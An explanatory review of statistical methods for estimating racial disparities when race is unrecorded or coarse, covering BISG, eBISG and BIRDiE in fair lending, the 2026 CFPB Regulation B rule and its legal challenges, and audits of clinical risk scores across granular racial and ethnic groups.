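eBISG uses a language model to turn each name into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for names with similar spelling or origins. A neural network trained on the embeddings and racial make-up of the listed surnames can then estimate the make-up of a surname that is not on the list. Another version uses a person's full name and was trained on two million voter records from Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana and South Carolina, where voters report their race.

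Dasanaike and Imai tested the method on voters whose records they had not used for training, a million from North Carolina and a million from Florida. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, in estimating the racial make-up of voters with unlisted surnames in each census tract, an area of a few thousand people.

| Group | North Carolina, BISG | North Carolina, full name | Florida, BISG | Florida, full name |
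|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 13.7 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 7.5 |
| Black | 10.0 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Hispanic | 12.2 | 3.0 | 8.1 | 5.3 |
| Asian | 6.2 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The error for Hispanic voters in North Carolina fell by three quarters, the largest improvement. Estimates for American Indian and Alaska Native voters did not improve. These groups make up less than 1% of the voters, so an error of 0.8 percentage points looks small but could be as large as their entire share.

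The gains were much smaller across all voters because the method does not change the estimates for listed surnames. The error for Black voters in North Carolina fell only from 7.9 to 7.5 points. The full-name version may also work less well outside the South, where the population differs from the one in its training data.

Ordinary BISG also makes different mistakes in rich and poor areas. Among voters with unlisted surnames, its predictions were worst for White people in the poorest tracts and for Black and Hispanic people in the wealthiest ones. Income affects who gets a loan, and high-earning Black applicants are among those BISG is most likely to count as White. The full-name version reduced this pattern considerably.

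#### The pull towards the majority

*Statistical Bias In Racial and Ethnic Disparity Estimates Using Bayesian Estimation* (Derby, Dowd and Mortenson, 2025) checked inferred labels against recorded ones by linking US tax data to data on race and ethnicity. It found that a version of BISG that also uses first names overstated the probability that non-White people were White, and therefore understated the differences between White and non-White taxpayers in the earned income tax credit, a benefit for people with low earnings.

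Even accurate probabilities would cause some of this blurring. Of 100 people who each have a 40% chance of being Black and a 58% chance of being White, about 40 are Black, and the method treats each of them as more likely to be White. More accurate probabilities therefore do not guarantee an accurate estimate of the gap between groups.

### From probabilities to a measured gap

Analysts usually use each applicant's set of race probabilities in one of two ways. Some assign each applicant the most likely race and treat that label as known. A stricter version includes only applicants whose highest probability exceeds a cut-off, such as 80%. Others use weighting, which counts an applicant with a 40% chance of being Black and a 58% chance of being White as 0.4 of a Black applicant and 0.58 of a White one.

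Suppose 2,000 people from one neighbourhood, all Black or White, apply for a loan. Based on their surnames, half have a 70% chance of being Black and the other half have a 20% chance. These probabilities are correct, so 700 people in the first half and 200 in the second are Black. Lender A approves 60% of Black applicants and 80% of White applicants, whatever their surnames. It therefore approves 66% of the first half and 76% of the second.

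An analyst who assigns everyone to their most likely race counts the whole first half as Black and the whole second half as White. The analyst then measures a gap of 10 percentage points, although the true gap is 20. Mislabelling usually shrinks the measured gap in this way.

Weighting does even worse here, giving approval rates of (0.7 × 660 + 0.2 × 760) / 900 = 68% for Black applicants and (0.3 × 660 + 0.8 × 760) / 1,100 = 73% for White applicants, a gap of only 5 points. Everyone within each half has the same probabilities, so the method detects only the part of the gap associated with surnames and addresses. It misses the lender's different treatment of Black and White applicants with the same surname.

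With two groups and a large sample, the weighted approval rate for a group minus its true rate equals −*C* / *p*, where *p* is the group's share of applicants. *C* is the average covariance between approval and group membership among people with the same surname and address. *C* is negative when the lender approves members of the group less often than others with the same surname and address. For Black applicants to lender A, *C* is −0.037 and *p* is 0.45, so weighting overstates their approval rate by 8 percentage points.

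Lender B discriminates by surname, approving 50% of the first half and 80% of the second, regardless of race. Weighting now gives the correct gap of 15 points, because race is related to approval only through surname. Assigning each person to their most likely race gives a gap of 30 points. This method can overstate or understate the gap, which makes its error harder to correct.

#### BIRDiE and its assumption

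*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) introduces BIRDiE, a method that combines BISG's probabilities with outcomes differently from weighting. Weighting is accurate only if race is unrelated to the outcome among people who share a surname, a place and any other characteristics in the data. BIRDiE instead assumes that *surname* is unrelated to the outcome among people who share a race, a place and those other characteristics. For example, it assumes that White applicants called Smith and Thomas have the same chance of a loan if they live in the same area and their other characteristics match.

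Under that assumption, the differences between surnames reveal the differences between races. If *b* and *w* are lender A's approval rates for Black and White applicants, the two halves give two equations:

0.7*b* + 0.3*w* = 66%

0.2*b* + 0.8*w* = 76%

The only solution is *b* = 60% and *w* = 80%, which is correct. Real data have thousands of surnames and only about six racial categories, so there are many more equations than unknowns. Solving them directly can produce impossible results, such as an approval rate above 100%. BIRDiE uses a statistical model that keeps the rates between 0 and 100% and shares information between areas.

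| Gap in approval rates, in percentage points | Lender A, which treats races differently | Lender B, which treats surnames differently |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 20 | 15 |
| Likeliest race | 10 | 30 |
| Weighting | 5 | 15 |
| Solving the equations | 20 | 60 |

If a lender discriminates by surname, BIRDiE's assumption is false and its estimate could be far too large, as the last row shows. Testing the assumption requires race labels, so an analyst without them has to choose between the methods based on how the lender makes decisions.

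McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on North Carolina voters, who report their race when they register. The true gap between Black and White voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points. The estimate from the most popular BISG-based method was 16.8 points, and BIRDiE's was 48.8. In the tests, BIRDiE reduced error by up to 84% compared with the standard approach.

Party registration is an unusually favourable test, because it is strongly related to race and officials do not use surnames to decide it. BIRDiE may do less well where outcomes differ between groups within a broad racial category. Asian applicants named Gupta, for example, are more likely than other Asian applicants to have high incomes, so their surname may predict whether they get a loan even after accounting for race. McCartan and colleagues suggest adding information about the national or ethnic origin of each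 surname.

#### Which method suits lending

Weighting would work for an automated lending model if the analyst's estimates of race took into account everything the model used. This is rarely realistic, because lenders consider income, debts and repayment history, all of which can differ by race among people with the same surname and address. Weighting will therefore usually understate the gap between racial groups.

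Fisher and colleagues cite an analysis of small-business loan applications from 2017 to 2019 in which the estimated gap in approval rates depended on how race was inferred. The gap was 1.4 percentage points when weighted with BISG and 2.3 points when using race probabilities estimated from photographs. Neither estimate used self-reported race, so the comparison doesn't show which is right.

Fisher and colleagues, who work for a company that sells fair-lending software, propose a simpler method related to BIRDiE. It solves the same kind of equations by ordinary regression and can work without the address. They tested it on partly synthetic data based on 2023 mortgage applications in Los Angeles, which record the applicant's race. They estimated the approval rate for Black applicants divided by the rate for White applicants. The typical error in this ratio was 10.6 percentage points with weighting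 and 2.2 with their method.

Leaving out the address matters because the regression can misestimate the racial gap when a lender's policy depends on location. In an earlier simulation, the regression measured the gap accurately when a lender based a fee directly on race. When the fee instead depended on the income of the applicant's neighbourhood, the estimate was materially wrong. So a method that works well for detecting deliberate discrimination may fail on a neutral policy that affects racial groups differently.

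### Keeping the labels probabilistic and private

A company that infers its users' race also creates a sensitive dataset that is wrong about many of them. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* describes how LinkedIn uses BISG without assigning anyone to a race or keeping the estimates.

Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have told the company their race. An AI fairness team estimates racial probabilities for other members from their surnames and postal areas. It randomly changes about 5% of the self-reported labels so nobody can be sure that a given answer is real. It also slightly lowers most of the very high probabilities, which would otherwise reveal which members had reported their race.

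The fairness team then encrypts its table and deletes the original. A product team, which holds the results of the AI system under test, encrypts those too. The software matches the two tables using scrambled member numbers and deletes those numbers before any analysis. The fairness team weights the encrypted results by the race probabilities, using a form of encryption that allows addition without decryption. Only the totals for each group are decrypted, and the system deletes all data about individual members afterwards.

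LinkedIn tested a system that ranks members by merging Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group and everyone else into another, and reported no significant sign of unfair ranking. For a second ranking system, which recommends items to members, it compared six groups and reported no significant difference in recommendation quality.

These results are only weak evidence that the systems are fair. LinkedIn uses weighting, which tends to shrink gaps, and its ranking systems presumably rely on much more than surnames and postal areas. According to the paper, members whose names and addresses say little about their race push measured gaps towards zero. LinkedIn also flags a gap only if the groups' confidence intervals do not overlap, which is stricter than the usual test of whether two rates differ. Merging three groups could hide a problem that affects only one of them.

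The privacy protections would work equally well with a different estimate of race. When LinkedIn compared its estimates with self-reported labels from a survey, adding first names did not help much, and removing addresses made the estimates worse for smaller groups. But the people who answered the survey differ from those who did not, so the comparison may not hold for most members.

### Disparate impact and the 2026 rule

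The legal reasons for measuring these gaps changed in 2026. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, where people are treated differently because of a characteristic such as race, from disparate impact, where a neutral policy disproportionately harms a group without sufficient justification. Regulation B had recognised both as possible grounds for a discrimination claim since 1977. A lender could defend a policy by showing that it met a legitimate business need, unless another policy could reasonably meet that need equally well with less disparate effects.

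Suppose a card issuer's model lowers the score of anyone who has moved in the past two years, and the issuer approves 50% of Black applicants and 70% of White applicants. Under the old rule, the issuer might have had to show that moving helped to predict missed payments. It could still have lost if another model predicted missed payments equally well with a smaller gap in approvals. Because the issuer would not have recorded race, the evidence for the 20-point gap would probably have come from BISG estimates of each applicant's race.

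On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact, and it took effect on July 21. Lenders still may not treat applicants differently because of race. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that they also may not use a neutral factor as a stand-in for race, if they intend to favour or disadvantage a group by doing so. A customer challenging the card issuer would therefore have to prove intent. This is especially hard with an automated model, because its developers may not know which combinations of factors track race.

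#### The Bureau's argument and its opponents'

The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the credit act, which it says lacks the language that provides for disparate-impact claims in some other anti-discrimination laws, according to WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations*. The federal law on employment discrimination, for example, also covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" workers, a phrase the credit act doesn't contain. The CFPB concluded that following the text mattered more than people's reliance on the old rule. A 2025 executive order had also told agencies to remove disparate impact from their rules and enforcement.

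Opponents reply that Congress wrote the credit act with disparate impact in mind. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, cites congressional reports on the act that endorsed the approach of *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 Supreme Court decision that established disparate impact in employment law. Congress later amended the credit act several times without rejecting that approach, and the Justice Department and seven other federal bodies accepted it in 1994.

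The most relevant Supreme Court precedent is a 2015 decision that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. The Court said that anti-discrimination laws cover such claims when their text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the actor's state of mind, and that reading fits the law's purpose. NCLC's argument about purpose and history is strong, but its argument about the text is weaker because it relies on the words "on the basis of", which could refer to either motives or effects.

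Courts will have to decide for themselves whether the credit act allows disparate-impact claims. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, they no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear law, so neither the old version of Regulation B nor the new one settles the question. A customer can still bring such a claim, but must persuade the court that the CFPB is wrong.

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, the advocacy group Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, filed the first in Washington in May 2026, Consumer Finance Monitor reported. The plaintiffs also object to how the CFPB made the rule, including a comment period of only 32 days. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, but adopted the rule as proposed.

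The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The National Consumer Law Center is one of the organisations representing them. Both suits also challenge parts of the rule that narrow a ban on discouraging applicants and that stop for-profit lenders from using race or sex as a condition for special credit programmes.

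#### Which laws still cover disparate impact

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages and other loans to buy or improve a home, and over loans secured by a home. In January 2026 the housing department proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation, but repeal would not overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 decision that the Act allows these claims.

For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, lenders must look to state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws against credit discrimination. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that the state's law may still cover disparate impact. These laws generally do not require a particular statistical test, but a lender that could be liable for a gap between groups has good reason to measure it.

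After the federal changes, disparate-impact claims remain available under federal law mainly for mortgages, where lenders already record race and so need BISG less. For most other loans, where lenders cannot ask about race, the clearest legal reason to estimate it now comes from the states.

Federal enforcement has weakened too. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). At the state level, the Mortgage Bankers Association sued in September to block a new disparate-impact rule in New Jersey, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The objection is serious because a lender that measures a racial gap and then changes its model to reduce it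 could face a claim that it took race into account. But a lender can choose between equally accurate models without scoring any applicant differently because of race.

BISG would remain useful even without disparate-impact laws. Under federal guidelines, examiners treat an unexplained gap in approval rates as a possible sign of disparate *treatment*, which is still illegal nationwide. They can use the gap to choose which files to read, though it cannot prove that a lender intended to discriminate.

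### What would happen without census race tables

BISG takes the racial make-up of surnames, neighbourhoods and the country from the census. If the Census Bureau dropped the race and ethnicity questions in 2030, as it has proposed, analysts would have no new surname table. They could get the make-up of larger areas from the American Community Survey, but surveys are too small to cover rare surnames. A survey of 1% of the population would find, on average, one person with a surname that 100 people share.

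Analysts could keep using the 2020 tables, which list 156,620 surnames and, for the first time, 53,616 first names. LinkedIn's system still uses 2010 tables. But neighbourhoods change. Suppose the neighbourhood in the first example went from 10% Black and 80% White to 30% Black and 60% White by 2035. If nothing else had changed, the applicant with the same surname would then have a 73% chance of being Black. The old table would still give 40%, and an analyst who used it to assign the most likely race would count the applicant as White.

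Surname data would become outdated too, especially for groups with many recent immigrants. The Census Bureau did not publish the 2020 name tables until April 2026. If it skipped the race questions in 2030, restored them in 2040 and took equally long to publish the results, the next surname table would appear in 2046.

The newer methods would not solve this problem. BIRDiE starts from BISG's probabilities, and eBISG's surname model is trained on the census surname table. Raking can correct some errors, but the survey it uses for statewide totals also relies on census data.

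The best alternative source of surname data is probably the voter files of the few states that record race, most of which are in the South. Researchers have used the files of six Southern states to build a list of 338,000 surnames with the racial make-up of each. But these files leave out anyone not registered to vote, including noncitizens. They would be least reliable for Asian and Hispanic people, many of whom have surnames that BISG already handles badly.

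Without new tables, analysts also could not use BISG for the new Middle Eastern or North African category. The 2020 tables count most people with those origins as White, so they don't show what share of people named Haddad, or of residents in a neighbourhood of Dearborn, Michigan, belong to the new category. If a lender rejected Lebanese American applicants at twice the rate of other White applicants, a BISG analysis would average the two groups together.

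## Emergency-room risk scores tested on 26 groups instead of four

Few datasets record both a coarse and a granular category for the same people, so researchers can rarely check how much the coarse categories hide. Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) had both for patients at a Boston emergency department. In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, they compared how well five medical risk scores performed across four coarse groups and then across 26 granular ones. On most of their measures, performance varied more within the coarse groups than between them.

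### The patients and the risk scores

The data cover 418,000 visits by 201,000 adults to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Patients mostly gave their race at registration, where they could choose a broad option such as "Asian" or a narrower one such as "Asian - Chinese". The researchers assigned each narrow group to White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and counted patients who had chosen only the broad option as a separate narrow group. The 26 groups account for about 390,000 visits. The comparison excludes the rest, which presumably include visits by patients of other or unknown race.

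The scores predict three outcomes:

- admission to hospital, which followed about 45% of visits
- a critical outcome, meaning death in hospital or transfer to intensive care within 12 hours (6%)
- a return to the emergency department within 72 hours of leaving it (3%)

Two of the five scores, NEWS and CART, are simple formulas based on vital signs and age that hospitals already used. The other three are logistic regressions, one for each outcome, which give a fixed weight to each of 64 features such as age, temperature, recent visits and existing illnesses. None of the five uses race, and Movva and colleagues did not address the debate over whether a medical score should. They trained the regressions on 30% of the patients, tested them on the other 70%, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. A more complex model produced a very similar pattern across groups.

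They measured performance by false positive rate, false negative rate, AUROC and AUPRC. The first two depend on the threshold above which the score flags a patient, while AUROC and AUPRC summarize performance across all possible thresholds.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, averaged over thresholds that catch increasing numbers of them. Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the outcome's base rate, about 0.45 for admissions and 0.03 for return visits.

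Suppose a score ranks six patients from highest to lowest risk, and in that order they are ill, healthy, ill, healthy, healthy, healthy. The ill patient ranks higher in seven of the eight possible pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, so the AUROC is 0.875. A threshold that catches only the first ill patient flags nobody else, for a precision of 1, and one that catches both ill patients also flags one healthy patient, for a precision of 2/3. The AUPRC is the average of these two precisions, or 0.83.

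### What the coarse categories hid

For each outcome and metric, Movva and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of performance across the four coarse groups. They also calculated it across the granular groups within each coarse group and averaged the four results. This average was larger than the standard deviation across the coarse groups for 9 of the 12 combinations of outcome and metric, and sometimes more than twice as large.

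Small groups give noisier results, which could produce this pattern by chance. To check, the researchers cut the coarse groups to about 15% of their original size to match the average granular group. Variation within coarse groups still exceeded variation between them for the same combinations.

The comparison gives every granular group equal weight, so within the White category, 1,297 visits by Eastern Europeans count as much as 225,000 visits by patients who chose only "White". The result therefore shows how much groups differ, not how many patients a score works unusually badly for.

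The table lists some of the groups whose AUPRC differed significantly from that of their coarse category.

| Granular group | Coarse category | Patients | Visits | AUPRC compared with the coarse category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian | White | 820 | 1,466 | Lower for all three outcomes |
| Colombian | Hispanic | 595 | 1,296 | Lower for admission |
| Mexican | Hispanic | 671 | 1,252 | Lower for admission |
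| South American | Hispanic | 496 | 1,055 | Lower for admission |
| Salvadoran | Hispanic | 633 | 1,482 | Higher for admission |

Korean and Southeast Asian patients were also often outliers within the Asian category.

The admission model missed a larger share of admitted Brazilian patients than of admitted White patients overall, and it wrongly flagged Brazilians less often. Brazilians accounted for only 0.6% of visits by White patients, so an audit of White patients as a whole could not have revealed this difference.

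For the three regressions, the researchers also tested whether any granular group differed significantly from its coarse category. In all 12 combinations of coarse category and outcome, at least one granular group had a significantly different false positive rate. The same was true of the false negative rate and AUPRC in 8 combinations each, and of AUROC in 6.

Some of these differences may be less certain than they look. Each test set contained 70% of a single pool of patients, so the results varied less from split to split than they would across fresh samples. With a fixed model, the confidence intervals would have been about two thirds as wide as they should be. For NEWS and CART, the researchers used bootstrapping, which draws new samples from the data with replacement and avoids this problem. With NEWS, at least one granular group still had a different false positive rate in 11 of the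 12 combinations, but a different AUROC in only two.

### Why performance differed

Group size had no significant correlation with any of the four metrics for admissions or critical outcomes, which is evidence against the idea that the models had too few examples of the smaller groups to learn from. For return visits, group size was correlated with two of the metrics, AUPRC and the false positive rate.

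A group's base rate, meaning how often the outcome occurred in it, explained more. Across the 26 groups, base rates correlated with AUPRC and the two error rates, with coefficients between 0.56 and 0.88. For example, the hospital admitted Brazilian patients less often than White patients overall. Base rates also differ within coarse categories outside this hospital. *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* (2025) analysed national survey data in which 11.2% of Asian Indian adults had diabetes, compared with 8.4% of adults in the "other Asian" group.

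Rates of illness also differed among the groups. Indian patients were 2.9 times as likely as the rest of their coarse category to have a diagnosis of hypothyroidism, and Korean patients were 3.5 times as likely as the rest of theirs to have a diagnosis of alcohol abuse. Accidental heroin poisoning was 12 times as common among Puerto Rican patients as among other Hispanic patients. Black patients who gave a narrower label, such as Cape Verdean or Caribbean, had fewer existing illnesses than those who chose only "Black". Movva and colleagues suggest that more of the patients with narrower labels may be immigrants, who tend to be healthier than Black people born in the United States.

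The same symptom or test result did not always imply the same risk across granular groups in the same coarse category. The researchers fitted two regressions within each coarse category, one that gave each feature the same weight for every granular group and one that let the weights differ. The second fitted significantly better in all four categories for admissions and critical outcomes, and in all but the Asian category for return visits.

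Nurses assign each arriving patient a severity score from 1 to 5, which was one of the features whose weight varied. The score's relationship to critical outcomes differed among granular groups within the White, Black and Asian categories, so nurses may judge the condition of some groups more accurately than that of others. The researchers found no such difference when they predicted admissions.

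### How much of the gap comes from base rates

A model can have a lower AUPRC without being worse at telling ill patients from healthy ones. If we duplicate each healthy patient among the six above, keeping the same scores, the AUROC stays at 0.875, but the AUPRC falls from 0.83 to 0.75 only because illness has become rarer.

Error rates also depend on the base rate. Even when predictions are perfectly calibrated, a lower-risk group tends to have a lower false positive rate and a higher false negative rate. Movva and colleagues say the model underpredicts risk for Brazilian patients, but the pattern of errors alone doesn't establish that.

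Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that this problem is general. In all the simple situations they analysed, even the best possible model could perform differently across groups when the groups' data differed, and more data would not remove these differences. AUROC is affected too, because patients with similar risks are harder to rank.

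They propose an additional check that reweights the whole population to resemble one group, then compares the model's results for the reweighted population and the group. Suppose a model misses 40% of the younger patients who need admission and 10% of the older ones, whatever their race. If 20% of the White patients who need admission are young, the model misses 16% of them. If 60% of the Brazilian patients who need admission are young, it misses 28%. Reweighting the White patients to match the Brazilian patients' ages raises their miss rate to 28% as well, so age explains the whole gap. If the Brazilian miss rate had been 40%, age would have left 12 percentage points of the gap unexplained.

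Pfohl and colleagues tried this on US census survey data. Differences in people's recorded characteristics explained more of the racial gaps in a model predicting income than in one predicting enrolment in public health insurance.

The check has a serious weakness, because a badly trained model can pass it. If the model in the example misses so many young patients only because its developers trained it on too few of them, the check will still attribute the gap to age. Even when age does explain the gap, Brazilian patients who need a bed would be more likely to go without one, and the hospital could respond by improving predictions for young patients.

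In the Boston study, the best evidence that the scores were wrong for some groups is that the features' weights differed between groups. A model that applies the same weights to everyone, without using the patient's group, therefore cannot be right for every group. Movva and colleagues did not calculate how much of each gap came from these differing weights and how much from base rates.

They also report that calibration was worse for some granular groups. In 8 of the 12 combinations of coarse category and outcome, at least one group's calibration error differed significantly from the category's. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because chance alone raises their measure of error in small groups. They sorted patients into ten bins by predicted risk and averaged the absolute gap between predicted and actual rates in each bin. With 1,000 test visits, even a perfectly calibrated admission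 model would show an error of about 3 percentage points, more than the 2.5 points they measured for all patients together.

### Who chose a granular label

White patients gave only the coarse label in 92% of visits, Black patients in 83%, Asian patients in 39%, and Hispanic patients in 9%. Most White and Black patients therefore remain in two large undivided groups, and the study shows much less about differences within those groups than within the Hispanic and Asian ones.

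These patients may have had no narrower identity, may not have found theirs on the list, or may not have known they could give one. Movva and colleagues found no clear link between giving a granular label and a patient's insurance, year of visit or how they arrived. But the Black patients who gave a granular label were healthier, so they do not represent everyone in the coarse category. More people might give a granular label on the 2024 federal form, which prints detailed options under each broad category.

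The result for Brazilians depends partly on a disputed classification. Movva and colleagues followed census guidelines, which count Brazilian Americans as White and not Hispanic. Counting them as Hispanic would have removed one of the clearest gaps inside "White" and changed the Hispanic comparison. The researchers think any way of merging the groups would probably hide important differences. This is plausible given how many differences they found, but they tested only one way of merging.

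All the data also come from one hospital. Boston's Brazilian or Korean patients may differ from those in Los Angeles in age, income and reasons for seeking care, so another hospital shouldn't assume that its scores fail for the same groups. It would have to test them on its own patients, and many hospitals would have too few patients in each group to do that.

### The cost of smaller groups

The table shows how the number of cases (people who actually have the outcome) limits what an audit can detect when a system misses 20% of those cases. The last column gives the smallest difference from a known coarse-group rate that would count as significant if the audit made 312 comparisons, as the Boston study did (26 groups × 3 outcomes × 4 metrics).

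| Cases in the group | 95% margin of error | Smallest significant gap, one comparison | Smallest significant gap, 312 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±11 points | 11 points | 21 points |
| 500 | ±3.5 points | 3.5 points | 7 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.1 points | 1.1 points | 2.1 points |

The usual standard of significance allows a 5% chance of a false alarm in each comparison, so 312 comparisons would produce about 16 false alarms even if no group truly differed. Movva and colleagues therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. With this correction, a gap must be nearly twice as large to count as statistically significant.

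A group can have many visits but few of the outcomes the model is meant to predict. The Boston data include 774 visits by Korean patients. At the hospital's average rates, these would include about 350 admissions but only 46 critical outcomes and 23 return visits. The miss rate for return visits did not differ significantly among Asian patients, but with so few cases, this is poor evidence that the model worked equally well for all of them.

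The same problem occurs in other medical models, even with coarse categories. *Real world deployment of a pancreatic cancer risk model* compared three ways of filling in missing data. When the hospital screened the 1% of patients with the highest predicted risk, the model caught seven, three or six of the 21 cancers among Asian and Pacific Islander patients (33%, 14% or 29%), depending on the method. One more detection would have changed the rate by almost five percentage points.

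*Predicting first-episode homelessness among US Veterans using longitudinal EHR data* (2026) had similar trouble with American Indian, Asian and Native Hawaiian veterans. One model's AUPRC for these groups was between about 2.5% and 6.3%, but the confidence intervals reached about 15%. The fairest model also depended on the measure of fairness. A language model tended to have the smallest gaps between racial groups, while a random forest, which averages many decision trees, did best for the group with the worst results. Choosing the model with the smallest gaps could therefore give the worst-served veterans less accurate predictions.

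#### Borrowing strength from other groups

Analysts can reduce the noise without merging groups by pulling each group's estimate towards an average. Small groups move the most because their own results are the least reliable. A simple version is:

estimate = *w* × (the group's own rate) + (1 − *w*) × (the average rate)

Here *w* = *V* / (*V* + *S*²), where *V* is the variance of the true rates across groups and *S* is the standard error of the group's own rate.

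Suppose the average miss rate is 20%, the groups' true rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the system misses 40% of the cases in one group. If the group has 50 cases, *w* is 0.44 and the estimate is 29%. With 500 cases the estimate is 38%, and with 5,000 it is almost 40%.

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) compared several methods of this kind. Three of them gave substantially more accurate estimates than calculating each group's rate separately. One of the three, a regression, can also use other information about the groups and provide confidence intervals.

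These methods improve accuracy on average, but they can hide an unusual group. If the system's true miss rate is 40% for a group with 50 cases, an estimate of 29% makes the system look much less harmful than it is. Pulling Korean patients' results towards the Asian average also restores some of the averaging that granular labels are meant to avoid. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) addresses this by using the data to set how much each group's estimate borrows from other groups. It applies the method to international school tests, where groups ranged from 2 students to more than 30,000.

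Education research also shows that models can borrow strength across groups without hiding real differences. Le, Angell and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Data Aggregation Practices*, used one such model, a multilevel model, to estimate physics scores for 19 Asian subgroups. The lowest-scoring subgroup finished an introductory university course knowing about as much as the highest-scoring subgroup had known at the start. Replacing the 19 estimates with a single Asian estimate gave final scores that were off by an average of 4 percentage points, equivalent to four or five weeks of learning.

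### Heart-risk equations in granular groups

A larger health study has since found gaps inside the Asian category but few inside the Hispanic one. In *Performance of the American Heart Association’s PREVENT Equations*, Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025) tested equations that estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease without using race. Doctors use such estimates to decide who might benefit from preventive treatment. The study followed 361,778 primary care patients in Northern California for an average of 8.1 years.

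The calibration slope in the table shows how much the observed risk rises when the predicted risk rises by one percentage point. The ideal value is 1, and Yan and colleagues take a lower value to mean that the equations overstate risk.

| Group | Patients | Cardiovascular events | Calibration slope (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 193,337 | 15,274 | 1.18 (1.11 to 1.25) |
| Black | 12,134 | 1,092 | 1.16 (1.09 to 1.23) |
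| All Hispanic | 40,897 | 2,249 | 1.02 (0.94 to 1.10) |
| Mexican | 19,528 | 1,074 | 1.01 (0.92 to 1.10) |
| Puerto Rican | 861 | 44 | 0.95 (0.54 to 1.36) |
| All Asian | 81,424 | 2,606 | 0.84 (0.78 to 0.90) |
| Asian Indian | 25,182 | 579 | 0.99 (0.90 to 1.08) |
| Filipino | 11,539 | 531 | 0.77 (0.72 to 0.82) |
| Chinese | 24,313 | 729 | 0.73 (0.67 to 0.80) |
| Race unknown | 22,386 | 604 | 0.71 (0.66 to 0.75) |

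The Asian average of 0.84 fits neither Asian Indian nor Chinese patients well. But the slopes of the Asian subgroups span 0.26, compared with 0.34 for the four coarse groups, so the subgroups differed less than the coarse groups did, unlike in Boston. Yan and colleagues judged the subgroup differences modest and concluded that the equations work well in all these populations. For Puerto Ricans, the interval is too wide to support any conclusion.

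The slope can also make the equations look better than they are. For Asian Indian patients the slope was almost perfect, yet the equations predicted at least 1.23 times as many events as occurred. For Chinese patients the ratio of predicted to actual events was 1.54.

Part of this excess probably comes from the study's design. The observed risks appear to be the share of patients who had an event during follow-up, which averaged about eight years, while the equations predict risk over ten years. This difference cannot explain why the ratio was highest for Chinese patients, who were followed for longer than most other Asian groups.

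Filipino and Mexican patients had similar ages, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes rates, but the equations overstated risk only for the Filipino patients. As in Boston, the same measurements seem to go with different risks in different groups.

*Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* found that an older US equation overstated risk for Chinese and Malay adults in Singapore, where the label "Asian" would cover most of the population. Recalibrating the equation with local data improved its predictions across ethnic groups in one cohort, but errors remained for Chinese adults and Malay women in another.

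### Missing and late race data

Patients with no recorded race can differ greatly from everyone else, so leaving them out can bias an audit, and the direction of the bias may vary between datasets. In the California study, they had the lowest rate of cardiovascular events of any coarse group, 2.7%, though their follow-up was also the shortest. At Stanford's hospital, *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (2019) found an elevated death rate among inpatients of unknown race, perhaps because staff cannot easily ask critically ill patients their race when they arrive.

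Labels can also arrive too late for an audit. In *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025) studied 5.3 million patients at more than 1,000 US primary care practices. The records show when each piece of information reached a national registry, so the researchers could reconstruct what an analyst would have seen at any earlier date. Race arrived late for 73% of patients, and at least 60 days late for more than half. Some clinics may have had the information before the registry received it.

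Patients whose race labels arrived late were older and sicker, made more visits and were more likely to be White, so an early analysis would make the population look healthier than it was. Gosciak and colleagues showed this with 1.8 million patients from the first quarter of 2018. When the quarter ended, the registry had race labels for only 59% of them. Across six conditions, tests and procedures, the rates for racial groups calculated at that point were wrong by an average of 2.15 percentage points. The rate of a common diabetes test among Hispanic patients was 5.6 points too low.

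Errors were often larger for individual practices, where 13% of estimates were wrong by more than 10 points. Late data could also hide a gap between groups. In Arkansas, early figures showed almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but complete data showed a gap of more than 5 points.

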